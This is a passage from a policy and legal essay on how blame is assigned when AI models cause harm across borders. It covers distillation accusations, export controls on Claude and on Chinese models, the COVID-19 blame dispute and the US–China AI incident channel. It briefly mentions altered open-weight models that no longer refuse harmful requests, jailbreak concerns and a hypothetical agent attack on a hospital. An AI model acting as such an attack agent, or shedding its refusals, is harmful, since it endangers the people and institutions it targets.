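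The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees cite federal investigations that found Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models. American AI companies generally forbid customers to train competing models on these outputs, so this would be a breach of contract and perhaps fraud. It is less certain that copying a model's outputs legally counts as theft.

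Distillation may not fully explain how well Chinese models perform. Uren reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI did not think it could account for Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI has good reason to complain about copying. Nathan Lambert, whose download figures appear earlier, thinks people overstate its effect and that it is becoming less important. The blog post *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes tests in which GLM-5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from, at finding and exploiting flaws, so if it was a copy, its developer must have added something. One of the flaws let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank.

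| | Qwen retrained by an American company | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Chinese model allegedly distilled from an American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Alibaba, China | Meta, United States | The Chinese developer's own |
| Source of later training | The American company's data | Outputs of DeepSeek's R1, China | Allegedly, outputs of an American model |
| Who made the final version | An American company | DeepSeek, China | A Chinese company |
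| Where a comparison of weights points | China | United States | China |
| Banned from the Pentagon in 2026 | Not automatically | Yes | Only if DeepSeek, High Flyer or an affiliate developed it |

No single test of origin works well for all three. The Llama version has American weights that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of a Chinese model, and if the accusation against DeepSeek is true, that Chinese model had learned partly from an American one. A model like Kimi K3 is still best described as Chinese, even if Moonshot copied a good deal, because Moonshot trained it and decided to publish it. Tracing every ability to its source would make Kimi K3 partly American, which nobody in Washington seems to want.

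The accusation of distillation can either strengthen or weaken the case for blaming China. If an agent built on a distilled model attacked a hospital, American officials could say that a Chinese company had copied a dangerous ability and then given it to everyone. Chinese officials could reply that an American company had created the ability and failed to protect it, which is roughly what Microsoft's president said about the NSA after WannaCry. Both could be right, but the person who ran the agent would still matter more than either company in assigning blame.

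### Fault or exposure

The laws in force only reduce American exposure to Chinese models. Congress could ban DeepSeek's AI from American military computers without finding that DeepSeek or China had harmed anyone, and the bans would be lawful even if neither had. Under international law they are at most retorsion, meaning an unfriendly but lawful response. The waivers support this reading, since they let the Pentagon keep using DeepSeek's AI where it needs to.

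Sanctions over distillation would hold particular companies at fault for what they took from American competitors, but would not hold anyone responsible for what others later did with the models. The House committees come closest to blaming the Chinese state when they write that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to catch up, but that accusation is also about how China acquired its technology.

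People may overlook the distinction after a serious attack. A minister could cite an existing official report that describes Chinese models as a threat the same day, and few listeners would ask whether its findings concerned hijacked customer-service agents, political bias or attacks on hospitals. In the invented case, keeping Chinese models out of the hospital group would not have prevented the attack either, because the group could lose its records to an agent built on Qwen or another Chinese model without using such a model itself.

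## When home countries restrict their own models: Llama, Claude and China's draft export controls

The American bans on Chinese models protect the United States. A home country can also restrict what its own companies send abroad, and both the United States and China have begun to do so. Such controls might prevent some harm, but they might also weaken the home country's simplest defence after an attack, that it had no part in the release.

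### A Chinese military tool built on Llama

In 2024 Washington was worried about an American open-weight model, Llama. That November, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers had further trained an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer questions on military subjects. They called the result ChatBIT and hoped it would help gather intelligence and support operational decisions.

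ChatBIT was probably not very good. The researchers wrote that it outperformed some models roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or say whether the army was using the tool. They trained it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Meta's head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, called "a drop in the ocean".

Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its terms. It also argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing heavily in its own AI. A few days later, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

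American critics blamed Meta and China for the Chinese military's use of Llama. At a Senate hearing in April 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, drew a "straight line" to that use from the company's briefings of Chinese officials. Meta called her testimony false. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, accused the company of working with the Chinese government. Critics questioned Meta's loyalty, but few people seem to have held the American government responsible for letting it publish the model.

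That is not surprising, because the United States saw itself as the likely victim and had no foreign home country to accuse. If the Chinese army had used ChatBIT to attack Taiwan, the attack would have been China's act regardless of the model, and Taiwan would have had little reason to complain to Washington.

### Washington's decision to leave open weights alone

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that advises the president, recommended against restricting open-weight models like Llama for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and proposed that the government keep watching for new risks.

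NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the same report, warns that hostile countries could use the weights of American models for target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. They could run the models on their own machines without the developers knowing. They could also partly get around American limits on chip exports, because they would need less computing power if somebody else had already trained the models.

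But NTIA did not know how much open models added to these risks. Hackers working for foreign states had already used OpenAI's closed models, although OpenAI said it had been able to disrupt them because the models ran on its own service. NTIA also expected openness to have a benefit, because developing countries that could get American open models might rely less on models from countries such as China.

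That hope now looks misplaced, because downloads of Chinese models overtook downloads of American models about a year later. Restricting Llama would more likely have sped this up than prevented it.

A country harmed by an agent built on Llama could quote NTIA's chapter as evidence that American officials foresaw misuse and let the releases continue. The United States could reply that the chapter shows it examined the question with some care. That would probably be the stronger argument in court, because general foresight of misuse is much less than the knowledge Albania had in *Corfu Channel*.

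The Biden administration wrote a rule on exports of model weights in January 2025, in its last days in office. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule covered certain closed models and exempted any model whose developer had published the weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The US government next tried to restrict two closed models. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners on its own staff. The firm calls the step unprecedented because the government was treating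 access to a model on a company's servers as an export.

*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Cybersecurity News (2026) adds that Amazon executives and reviewers at the NSA had raised concerns about jailbreaks.

Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented"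 by the models, the risk that they would reach the wrong users.

An essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), argues that the order was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. That may be right, but a single letter to Anthropic immediately cut off every user in the world from two models. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same letter would not have stopped existing copies from running.

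The episode also makes it harder for Washington to deny that it can control closed models. Suppose a criminal had used Fable 5 against Malaysian ministries in July. Malaysia could have pointed out that American officials had examined the model's risks weeks earlier and then let foreigners use it again. Malaysia would still have had to show that those officials knew of a danger to Malaysia, since they had been looking mainly for dangers to the United States.

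### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

The hospital case suggests some points at which governments might be able to intervene. The home country can delay or forbid the model's release. After release, an attacker who wants to run a very large model usually has to rent specialised processors, and the country where those processors are located can require customer checks or restrict sales to foreigners. A government could also press Hugging Face to remove altered versions that no longer refuse harmful requests.

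The home country can't control most of these later chokepoints. If someone runs Qwen on rented servers in Virginia, American officials can do much more about it than Chinese officials.

An article in Just Security argues that requiring developers to verify the identities of people who download their models would defeat the purpose of open access and do little about misuse at home.

The First Amendment may also limit the American government's power to restrict the release of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should protect speech anyway. China's government faces no comparable limit, so it could be easier to blame politically for a release it allowed. It would not be easier to blame legally, because a state cannot use its domestic law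 to excuse a breach of international law.

### Beijing's mixed signals

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. Officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, attributed the idea to concern about the models' hacking abilities and compared it with the American order on Claude.

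Ten days later Xi Jinping seemed to say the opposite, telling the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which topped a well-known coding leaderboard within a day, according to The Wire China.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into that line. The second of the four views Xi set out in the speech called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security, even when the two conflict. Webster concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

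Chinese developers had commercial reasons to keep publishing. Uren cites Zhipu's director of product, Zixuan Li, who said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now" for people to use the company's models. The phrase leaves room for a change of policy once enough foreigners depend on the models. Uren suspected in July that powerful open releases were coming to an end, but China's proposals three months later were much milder than a halt to such releases.

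### What the October draft covers

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed changes to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (Xinhua, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). The changes would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power.

The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. It would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026). Chinese law uses that term for the most sensitive data, such as data bearing on national security. Exporters would need a licence for AI-assisted tools that find software vulnerabilities.

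China's draft would restrict exports of general-purpose models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). But it would exempt models that developers have already published, and a developer that publishes a new one would get an automatic licence. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that this licence would be approved more or less as soon as the company applied, according to Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

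| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Keeps an already published model online | No control |
| Publishes a new general-purpose model below 2 trillion parameters | No control based on size |
| Publishes a new model above 2 trillion parameters | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines | Licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
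| Sells access to a restricted model through an app or API (a connection for other programs) | No control |
| Exports AI technology for generating malware | Ban |

A company would need an ordinary licence to install its largest model at one foreign bank, but would get an automatic licence to release the same model to everyone, including criminals. The ministry says the automatic licence is meant to support open-source development. It also expects most AI technology to remain free to export.

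A size limit is also a crude way to identify dangerous models. The version of Qwen used in LameHug had 32 billion parameters, about one sixtieth of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion, is also under the limit. Kimi K3 would exceed it, but Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights in July, which would exempt it.

It is less clear how the ban on malware technology would apply to a general-purpose model that also writes malware. Read broadly, the ban could stop companies from publishing almost any capable coding model. The ministry surely does not intend this, given what it says about open source. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which is good at exploiting software flaws, became available for download while the draft was open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

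The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries did not appear to have issued a final list by early December. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies have to register before certain transfers, such as licensing a technology for use abroad. They have to state the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price on the registration form. A developer that publishes weights could not provide most of these details, which suggests that officials designed the form for ordinary sales.

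### Moonshot's own limits

Moonshot went further than the draft would require. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and exercises while preserving its general coding skills. Its stated aim, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), is to avoid publishing weights that would advance the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability.

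Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the model with a similar version it had trained without these precautions. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent and the version without precautions scored 90.5 percent, so the precautions doubled the failure rate. But Moonshot's previous model had scored 33 percent, according to The Next Web, so the new one still gave attackers a much better tool.

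Keeping a model from learning a skill is harder to undo than training it to refuse, because an attacker has to find suitable data and teach the model the skill. Every copy also has the same limitation, so Moonshot does not need to know who has downloaded it. The drawback is that defenders get a weaker model too, and Hugging Face needed a capable one in July.

Moonshot's standard is weaker than it sounds. A model could match the best closed systems without extending the frontier, yet publishing it would give attackers an ability that no provider could cut off. Moonshot also chose the standard itself and could drop it for the next model.

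It is hard to say how much Beijing influenced the decision. Moonshot had to filter the data before it finished training, so it probably made the choice before the draft appeared on 16 October. But companies already knew in July that officials were considering limits, and the commerce ministry consulted major companies before the draft appeared, as its spokesperson says in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

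If someone used K3.1 Pro to attack a hospital, Moonshot could show that it had tested for the danger and given up some performance to reduce it. The victims could reply that Moonshot knew from the same test how capable the model still was. A developer that had never run the test would have no such result to explain, but it would have been more careless than Moonshot.

### Would an approval make China easier to blame?

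China would face a similar difficulty if the draft became law. In a new version of the hospital case, a Chinese company trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, receives its automatic licence and publishes the weights. After the attack, the harmed country's minister can point to the Chinese government's written approval of the release. Without the licensing system, the minister could complain only that China had failed to intervene, which is harder to explain to the public. In its dispute with Israel over Pegasus, France could likewise point out that Israel had licensed the exports.

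The document would change less in law, because the attack would still not be China's act. A due diligence claim would depend on what officials knew when they approved the model. Officials who approve applications automatically may know little more than the model's name and size, but they would know much more if they required test results first. If those results showed that the model could take over hospital networks without help, and officials approved it anyway, a negligence claim would be considerably stronger. The harmed country would still have to persuade a court that the duty of due diligence covers publishing a model.

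Although this seems to reward governments for not looking, international courts have also given states credit for supervising companies properly. In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires suitable rules and some vigilance in enforcing them, including against private companies. Deep-sea mining offers a closer parallel, because a company needs a state to sponsor it before it can explore the international seabed, and the state accepts duties by doing so. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, the sponsoring state is not liable for damage from the company's violations if it has adopted suitable laws and taken reasonable steps to secure compliance.

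No treaty offers China that bargain for AI models, but it could similarly argue that it had identified malware generation as a danger, banned exports of the technology and consulted experts about where to draw the line. This defence would be reasonable if the attacker had used a tool smuggled out of China, but weak if the model had received an automatic licence, because officials would have exercised hardly any vigilance over it.

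The draft also doesn't cover attacks launched from inside China, where China's duty is clearest. An export ban applies only when technology leaves the country, so it would not stop a hacker in Zhuhai from using an AI malware generator against Malaysia. Chinese criminal law already prohibits hacking, so Malaysia would judge China's diligence mostly by whether the police enforced that law.

China would not escape blame by abandoning the draft either. Foreign governments already know that it can tell its AI companies what to do, and it has made them submit public chatbots for security assessment since 2023. Few people would believe that Beijing was powerless to stop a release, with or without a licensing system. So a licence would probably add less blame for China than for a government that had no control over its developers.

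None of the disputes so far has involved an open-weight model that a government formally approved, so the political effect of approval is still a guess. An automatic licence looks like a bad choice for Beijing, because the ministry would have formally approved the release but officials would have no good reason to give for allowing it. If officials tested the largest models and sometimes delayed or refused a release, they would have to defend more decisions, but they could at least show another government what they had checked.

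## How blame affects rivalry: COVID-19 and the US–China channel for AI incidents

Doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan found the first known cases of COVID-19 in December 2019. By April 2020, foreign politicians were demanding that China be held accountable for the pandemic, although nobody had established how the virus first reached people, and nobody has since. In June 2025 an expert group at the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that most of the available evidence suggested that it had spread from animals, but the group could not rule out a laboratory leak. The CIA considers a leak more likely, but has low confidence in that judgment.

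COVID-19 is the best-documented recent case of governments blaming a country for something harmful that came from it. It suggests how a similar dispute over an AI agent might develop, and what the AI incident channel that China and the United States announced in September 2026 would have to prevent.

### Australia's call for an inquiry

On 19 April 2020, Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry into the virus's origins. Prime Minister Scott Morrison then suggested giving health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. About a week after Payne spoke, China's ambassador, Cheng Jingye, told an Australian newspaper that Chinese consumers might decide not to buy Australian wine and beef. China started restricting Australian goods on 12 May.

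| Goods | What China did | Trade with China beforehand | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | Suspended four abattoirs in May 2020 and others later | The four supplied about a third of beef exports to China | December 2024 for the last abattoirs |
| Barley | Tariffs of 80.5 percent from May 2020 | About A$916 million in 2018–19 | August 2023 |
| Coal | Unofficial ban from about October 2020 | Roughly A$14 billion in 2019 | Early 2023 |
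| Lobster | Customs delays, then an effective ban, from November 2020 | More than A$700 million in 2019 | December 2024 |
| Wine | Tariffs of up to 212 percent from November 2020, later up to 218 percent | About A$1.1 billion in 2019 | March 2024 |

The Australian government put the affected trade at about A$20 billion a year. China's official reasons for the restrictions were dumping, faulty labels and health rules, never the inquiry. It had opened the barley investigation in November 2018, before the pandemic. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, which included the call for an inquiry, Australia's ban on Huawei and its laws against foreign interference. The inquiry probably made an existing quarrel much worse.

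On 19 May 2020, the day the barley tariffs took effect, the WHO's member states passed a resolution calling for an impartial evaluation of the international response to the pandemic and asking the WHO to help find the source of the virus. More than 130 countries sponsored it, and China supported it. The shared date is weak evidence of a connection, because the barley investigation had reached its deadline that day. Still, China accepted a request that came from most of the world and didn't accuse China of anything, though it treated Australia's own request as an insult.

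The restrictions did not make Australia withdraw its call. Many exporters found other buyers, and China kept buying Australian iron ore, which it needed. China began lifting the restrictions only after Australians elected a new government in May 2022, and it took about two years to lift them all.

### Missouri's lawsuit

Two days after Payne spoke, the US state of Missouri sued China, its Communist Party, several ministries and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Missouri made three claims about the outbreak itself, accusing the defendants of letting the virus spread and of dangerous laboratory work. In its fourth claim, it accused China of hoarding masks and other protective equipment while hiding how serious the disease was.

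A federal judge dismissed the whole case in 2022, because American law generally gives foreign states immunity from lawsuits. In January 2024 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the three claims over the outbreak but revived the one about hoarding. Buying up masks is a commercial activity, and foreign states aren't immune from lawsuits over commercial activity that directly affects the United States.

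China did not defend the case, so nobody challenged Missouri's evidence in court. On 7 March 2025 the judge ordered the defendants to pay about $24.5 billion. He accepted Missouri's estimate of about $8.2 billion in lost tax revenue and tripled it under antitrust law.

Missouri does not appear to have collected anything. Its attorney general talked about seizing Chinese-owned farmland, but the Chinese state doesn't own land that belongs to a private Chinese company. In late 2025 Missouri asked the State Department to deliver formal notice of the judgment to China, which American law requires before a court can let anyone seize a foreign state's assets. In December 2025 Missouri announced that the city of Wuhan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the virology institute had sued it in a Wuhan court for about 356 billion yuan ($50 billion), claiming damage to their reputations.

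An American state that sued China over the hospital attack would have trouble finding an equivalent of the mask purchases, because a private company published the model.

### Blame and public hostility

*Americans Fault China for Its Role in the Spread of COVID-19* reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,003 American adults in June and July 2020. Seventy-eight percent said the Chinese government's early handling of the outbreak deserved a great deal or a fair amount of the blame for the virus's global spread. Half wanted the United States to hold China responsible even if economic relations got worse, while 38 percent preferred to protect relations. The share with an unfavourable view of China had risen from 66 percent in March to 73 percent.

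The share rose seven points in about four months. But it had already climbed from 47 percent in 2018 to 60 percent in 2019, during the trade war, so the pandemic added to hostility that was already growing.

Attitudes changed faster in Australia. Pew's *Unfavorable Views of China Reach Historic Highs in Many Countries* (2020), which covered 14,276 people in 14 countries that summer, found that 81 percent of Australians had an unfavourable view of China, 24 points more than a year earlier. Annual polls by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, show that trust in China fell from 52 percent in 2018 to 23 percent in March 2020 and 16 percent in 2021. Most of that fall came before Payne's remarks. Between the 2020 and 2021 polls, the share of Australians who saw China as more of a security threat than an economic partner rose from 41 to 63 percent. That rise is at least as likely to have come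 from the trade restrictions as from blame for the virus.

None of these polls can show that blame caused hostility. Pew found that people who thought China had handled the pandemic badly were more likely to dislike China, but people who already disliked China may have been quicker to find fault. An experiment that randomly assigned some people to read an accusation would better test whether blame causes hostility, though it would measure reactions over minutes, not years.

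### Missing information about the virus

China withheld information about COVID-19 before any foreign government had accused it of much, so fear of embarrassment at home explains the secrecy better than foreign blame does. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus days before Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, published its genome on 11 January. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

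Cooperation got harder as the accusations grew. An international team went to Wuhan in early 2021, and the WHO's director-general said the team had struggled to get raw data. When the WHO proposed a second phase that July, including audits of Wuhan laboratories, a Chinese vice-minister of health rejected the plan as arrogant towards science. In 2025, the WHO's experts were still asking for genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets and information about safety in the city's laboratories.

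The accusations gave Chinese officials a respectable reason to refuse these requests, because they could describe a request for laboratory records as an attack on the country. China might have refused even without the accusations, particularly if the records were embarrassing. The United States also lost information when President Trump withdrew it from the WHO in January 2026, partly because he thought the organization had been too deferential to Beijing.

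### From accusation to silence

Blame could harden rivalry over AI. A government accuses a model's home country, which denies responsibility and withholds evidence. One side then retaliates, and both sides have less reason to warn each other the next time.

| Step | Support from COVID-19 | How a published model differs |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Strong. Politicians accused China before anyone knew the origin | Investigators may identify the model quickly, so an accusation can look better founded than it is |
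| Denial | Strong. A Chinese official suggested in March 2020 that the US army had brought the virus to Wuhan | The developer openly says it made the model, so a denial would concern who ran the agent |
| Withheld evidence | Partial. China kept back evidence, but it had started before the accusations | Anyone can test the weights. Only the developer and its government have the results of tests before release |
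| Retaliation | Fairly strong for Australia, though China had other grievances | Either country could restrict chips, models or companies, and both already do |
| Less warning next time | Weak and mixed | The home country usually has nothing to warn about once others run the copies |

The last step is the most worrying, and there is some reason to fear it. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The South African government complained that they were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. Yet South African scientists reported two more variants in 2022. When the WHO asked China about a wave of respiratory illness among children in November 2023, China supplied data the next day. Governments do not necessarily stop sharing information after they have suffered for a disclosure or been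 blamed for secrecy.

A dispute over an AI incident might be easier to calm than the one over COVID-19, because China would have less control over the evidence. It controlled access to Wuhan, but it could not stop a laboratory in Canberra or Washington from testing a downloaded copy of Qwen.

Unlike a virus, the agent that attacked the hospital had an operator. Evidence about the operator could be in any country, but many people would assume that Beijing was hiding it, just as they assume Beijing is hiding evidence about COVID-19.

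### What the two governments agreed in September

Washington and Beijing negotiated over AI incidents while their officials were still criticising each other. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety. On 9 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Eleven days later, in Manhattan, he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials led by Vice Premier He Lifeng. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

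The leaders approved the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the result, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes passages from both governments' texts. The American text creates a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and states that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text includes the same agreement but refers to "AI incidents". Washington expected the next exchange by November, and Beijing expected it in November.

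Each government described the channel in one sentence. Neither sentence defines an incident or specifies who must report one, how quickly, or what the other side should do with the report.

On the White House's website, the menu above the fact sheet still linked to a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19". Xi evidently did not see the dispute over the virus's origins as a reason to refuse a channel for AI incidents, so a country can cooperate with a government that still blames it for something else.

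### What counts as an incident, and who warns whom

The original American proposal covered only AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The September texts did not repeat this limit and may have dropped it. If it still applies, an attack on one hospital group might not qualify, though an attack on several at once surely would.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the only public hint about who should warn whom. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises him as saying that either nation could use the channel to alert the other promptly to serious incidents "involving its models". This most naturally means that each country reports on its own models. On that reading, if an American company found that its agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, as OpenAI's agents did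 in Australia, Washington would tell Beijing.

That arrangement suits closed models, whose developers keep records, but China cannot report an attack by a downloaded copy of Qwen if neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government knows about it. If "its models" is read more loosely, the United States could also raise an incident involving a Chinese model. The channel would then be useful for incidents involving open-weight models, but the first message would come from the victim and might sound like an accusation.

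Neither government has said whether the channel covers open-weight models. Nothing in the texts excludes them, and "AI incidents" would ordinarily include an attack with a downloaded model. At the summit Xi also proposed that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", which fits what happened to the hospital better than it fits a laboratory accident. But he was talking about the dialogue in general, and his remark does not oblige either government to use the channel.

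International health law is much clearer, and COVID-19 still went badly. Under the WHO's regulations, a country has to assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours, using a set of questions to decide whether it may become an international emergency. If it may, the country has to report it within another 24 hours. The WHO can also act on reports from elsewhere and ask the country to confirm them. Defining a reportable AI incident therefore would not guarantee prompt warnings. But without a definition, a government that stays silent can always say it didn't think the event was serious enough to report.

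### What happened in November

Bessent expected the two sides to discuss testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to advance it. Two days before that meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange or said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

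Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. This official account does not mention the incident channel. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

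By early December neither government appeared to have published a definition of an incident, a contact point or a result from a separate session on AI. Officials may have agreed on more in private, and it would be normal to keep contact details secret. In Shenzhen the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

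### Is the channel worth having?

Supporters mostly claim modest benefits. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think the talks would give Washington useful insight into Beijing's progress and weaknesses. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, welcomed the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management, which he thought could make the calmer relationship less dependent on the two leaders getting on well. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could get in the way.

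According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel with Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He says China and the United States share no criteria for when to give notice and no understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. His criticism supports finishing the channel rather than abandoning it.

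Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is more doubtful about the politics. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), she says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a means of competing, which makes it hard to take aggressive action together. Much evidence supports her view. The United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China three days before the Shenzhen meeting. After the September summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). By contrast, China's foreign ministry describes the UN as the main channel for governing AI in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

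An older episode is more worrying than any of these disagreements. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary called his Chinese counterpart, who refused to take the call. China's defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two militaries had a line for this purpose, but the Chinese side was too angry to use it. An accusation over an AI agent could easily lead one side to refuse to talk again.

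Trade officials also seem an odd choice to run such a channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place within the countries' economic and trade consultations. Bessent and He know each other well and can reach their presidents, which would help in a crisis. But they are also bargaining over tariffs and soybeans, so each might wonder whether the other was using an incident to gain an advantage. People who deal with intrusions every day would also understand an alert faster.

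The channel needs few resources, though, and could be useful even if it didn't work every time. Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it in July. If American agents attacked a Chinese power company, a private message within hours from a government that knew whose they were could prevent a serious misjudgement.

### Using the channel when nobody knows the operator

Suppose the hospital group is in Ohio and the rest of the case is unchanged. American investigators have traced the altered model on the seized servers to Alibaba's Qwen, but nobody knows who ran the agent.

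If each country reports only on its own models, neither uses the channel to report the attack, and Beijing learns of it from the news. American politicians who have heard that China promised to report incidents "involving its models" may conclude that it broke the promise, so a badly worded agreement could cause the suspicion it is supposed to prevent.

If the United States can start the exchange, it could send Beijing a description of the attack, a digital fingerprint of the altered file and the addresses of the servers. It would make sense to add that investigators have identified the model but not the operator, and that the United States is accusing nobody. It could then ask questions that China can answer.

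- Did Alibaba or Chinese regulators test this version for hacking before release, and what did they find?
- Have Chinese investigators seen the same altered model in other attacks, including attacks on Chinese victims?
- Does the pseudonym of the person who uploaded the altered model match an account on a Chinese website that hosts models?
- Did any of the payments for the servers pass through a Chinese bank?

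Even without the operator's name, China could show what it had checked. American officials would find "We found no such account, and here are the test results" harder to dismiss than a plain denial. They would also have a reason to accept it, because they would need China to believe the same answer from them if somebody used Llama against a hospital in Shanghai.

The altered model is public, so giving Beijing the model's fingerprint would reveal little that is secret. But if the operator worked for Chinese intelligence, sending the server logs would reveal what American investigators knew and give the operator time to destroy evidence. Washington would therefore probably withhold the logs while it suspected China, and Beijing would probably notice that some information was missing. The channel works best when each government already thinks the other is innocent, and in this case Washington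 has not yet ruled China out.

A message to Beijing would also not help stop an agent still running, unless the agent was using Alibaba's own service or computers in China. Otherwise the urgent call would go to the company that rented out the servers.

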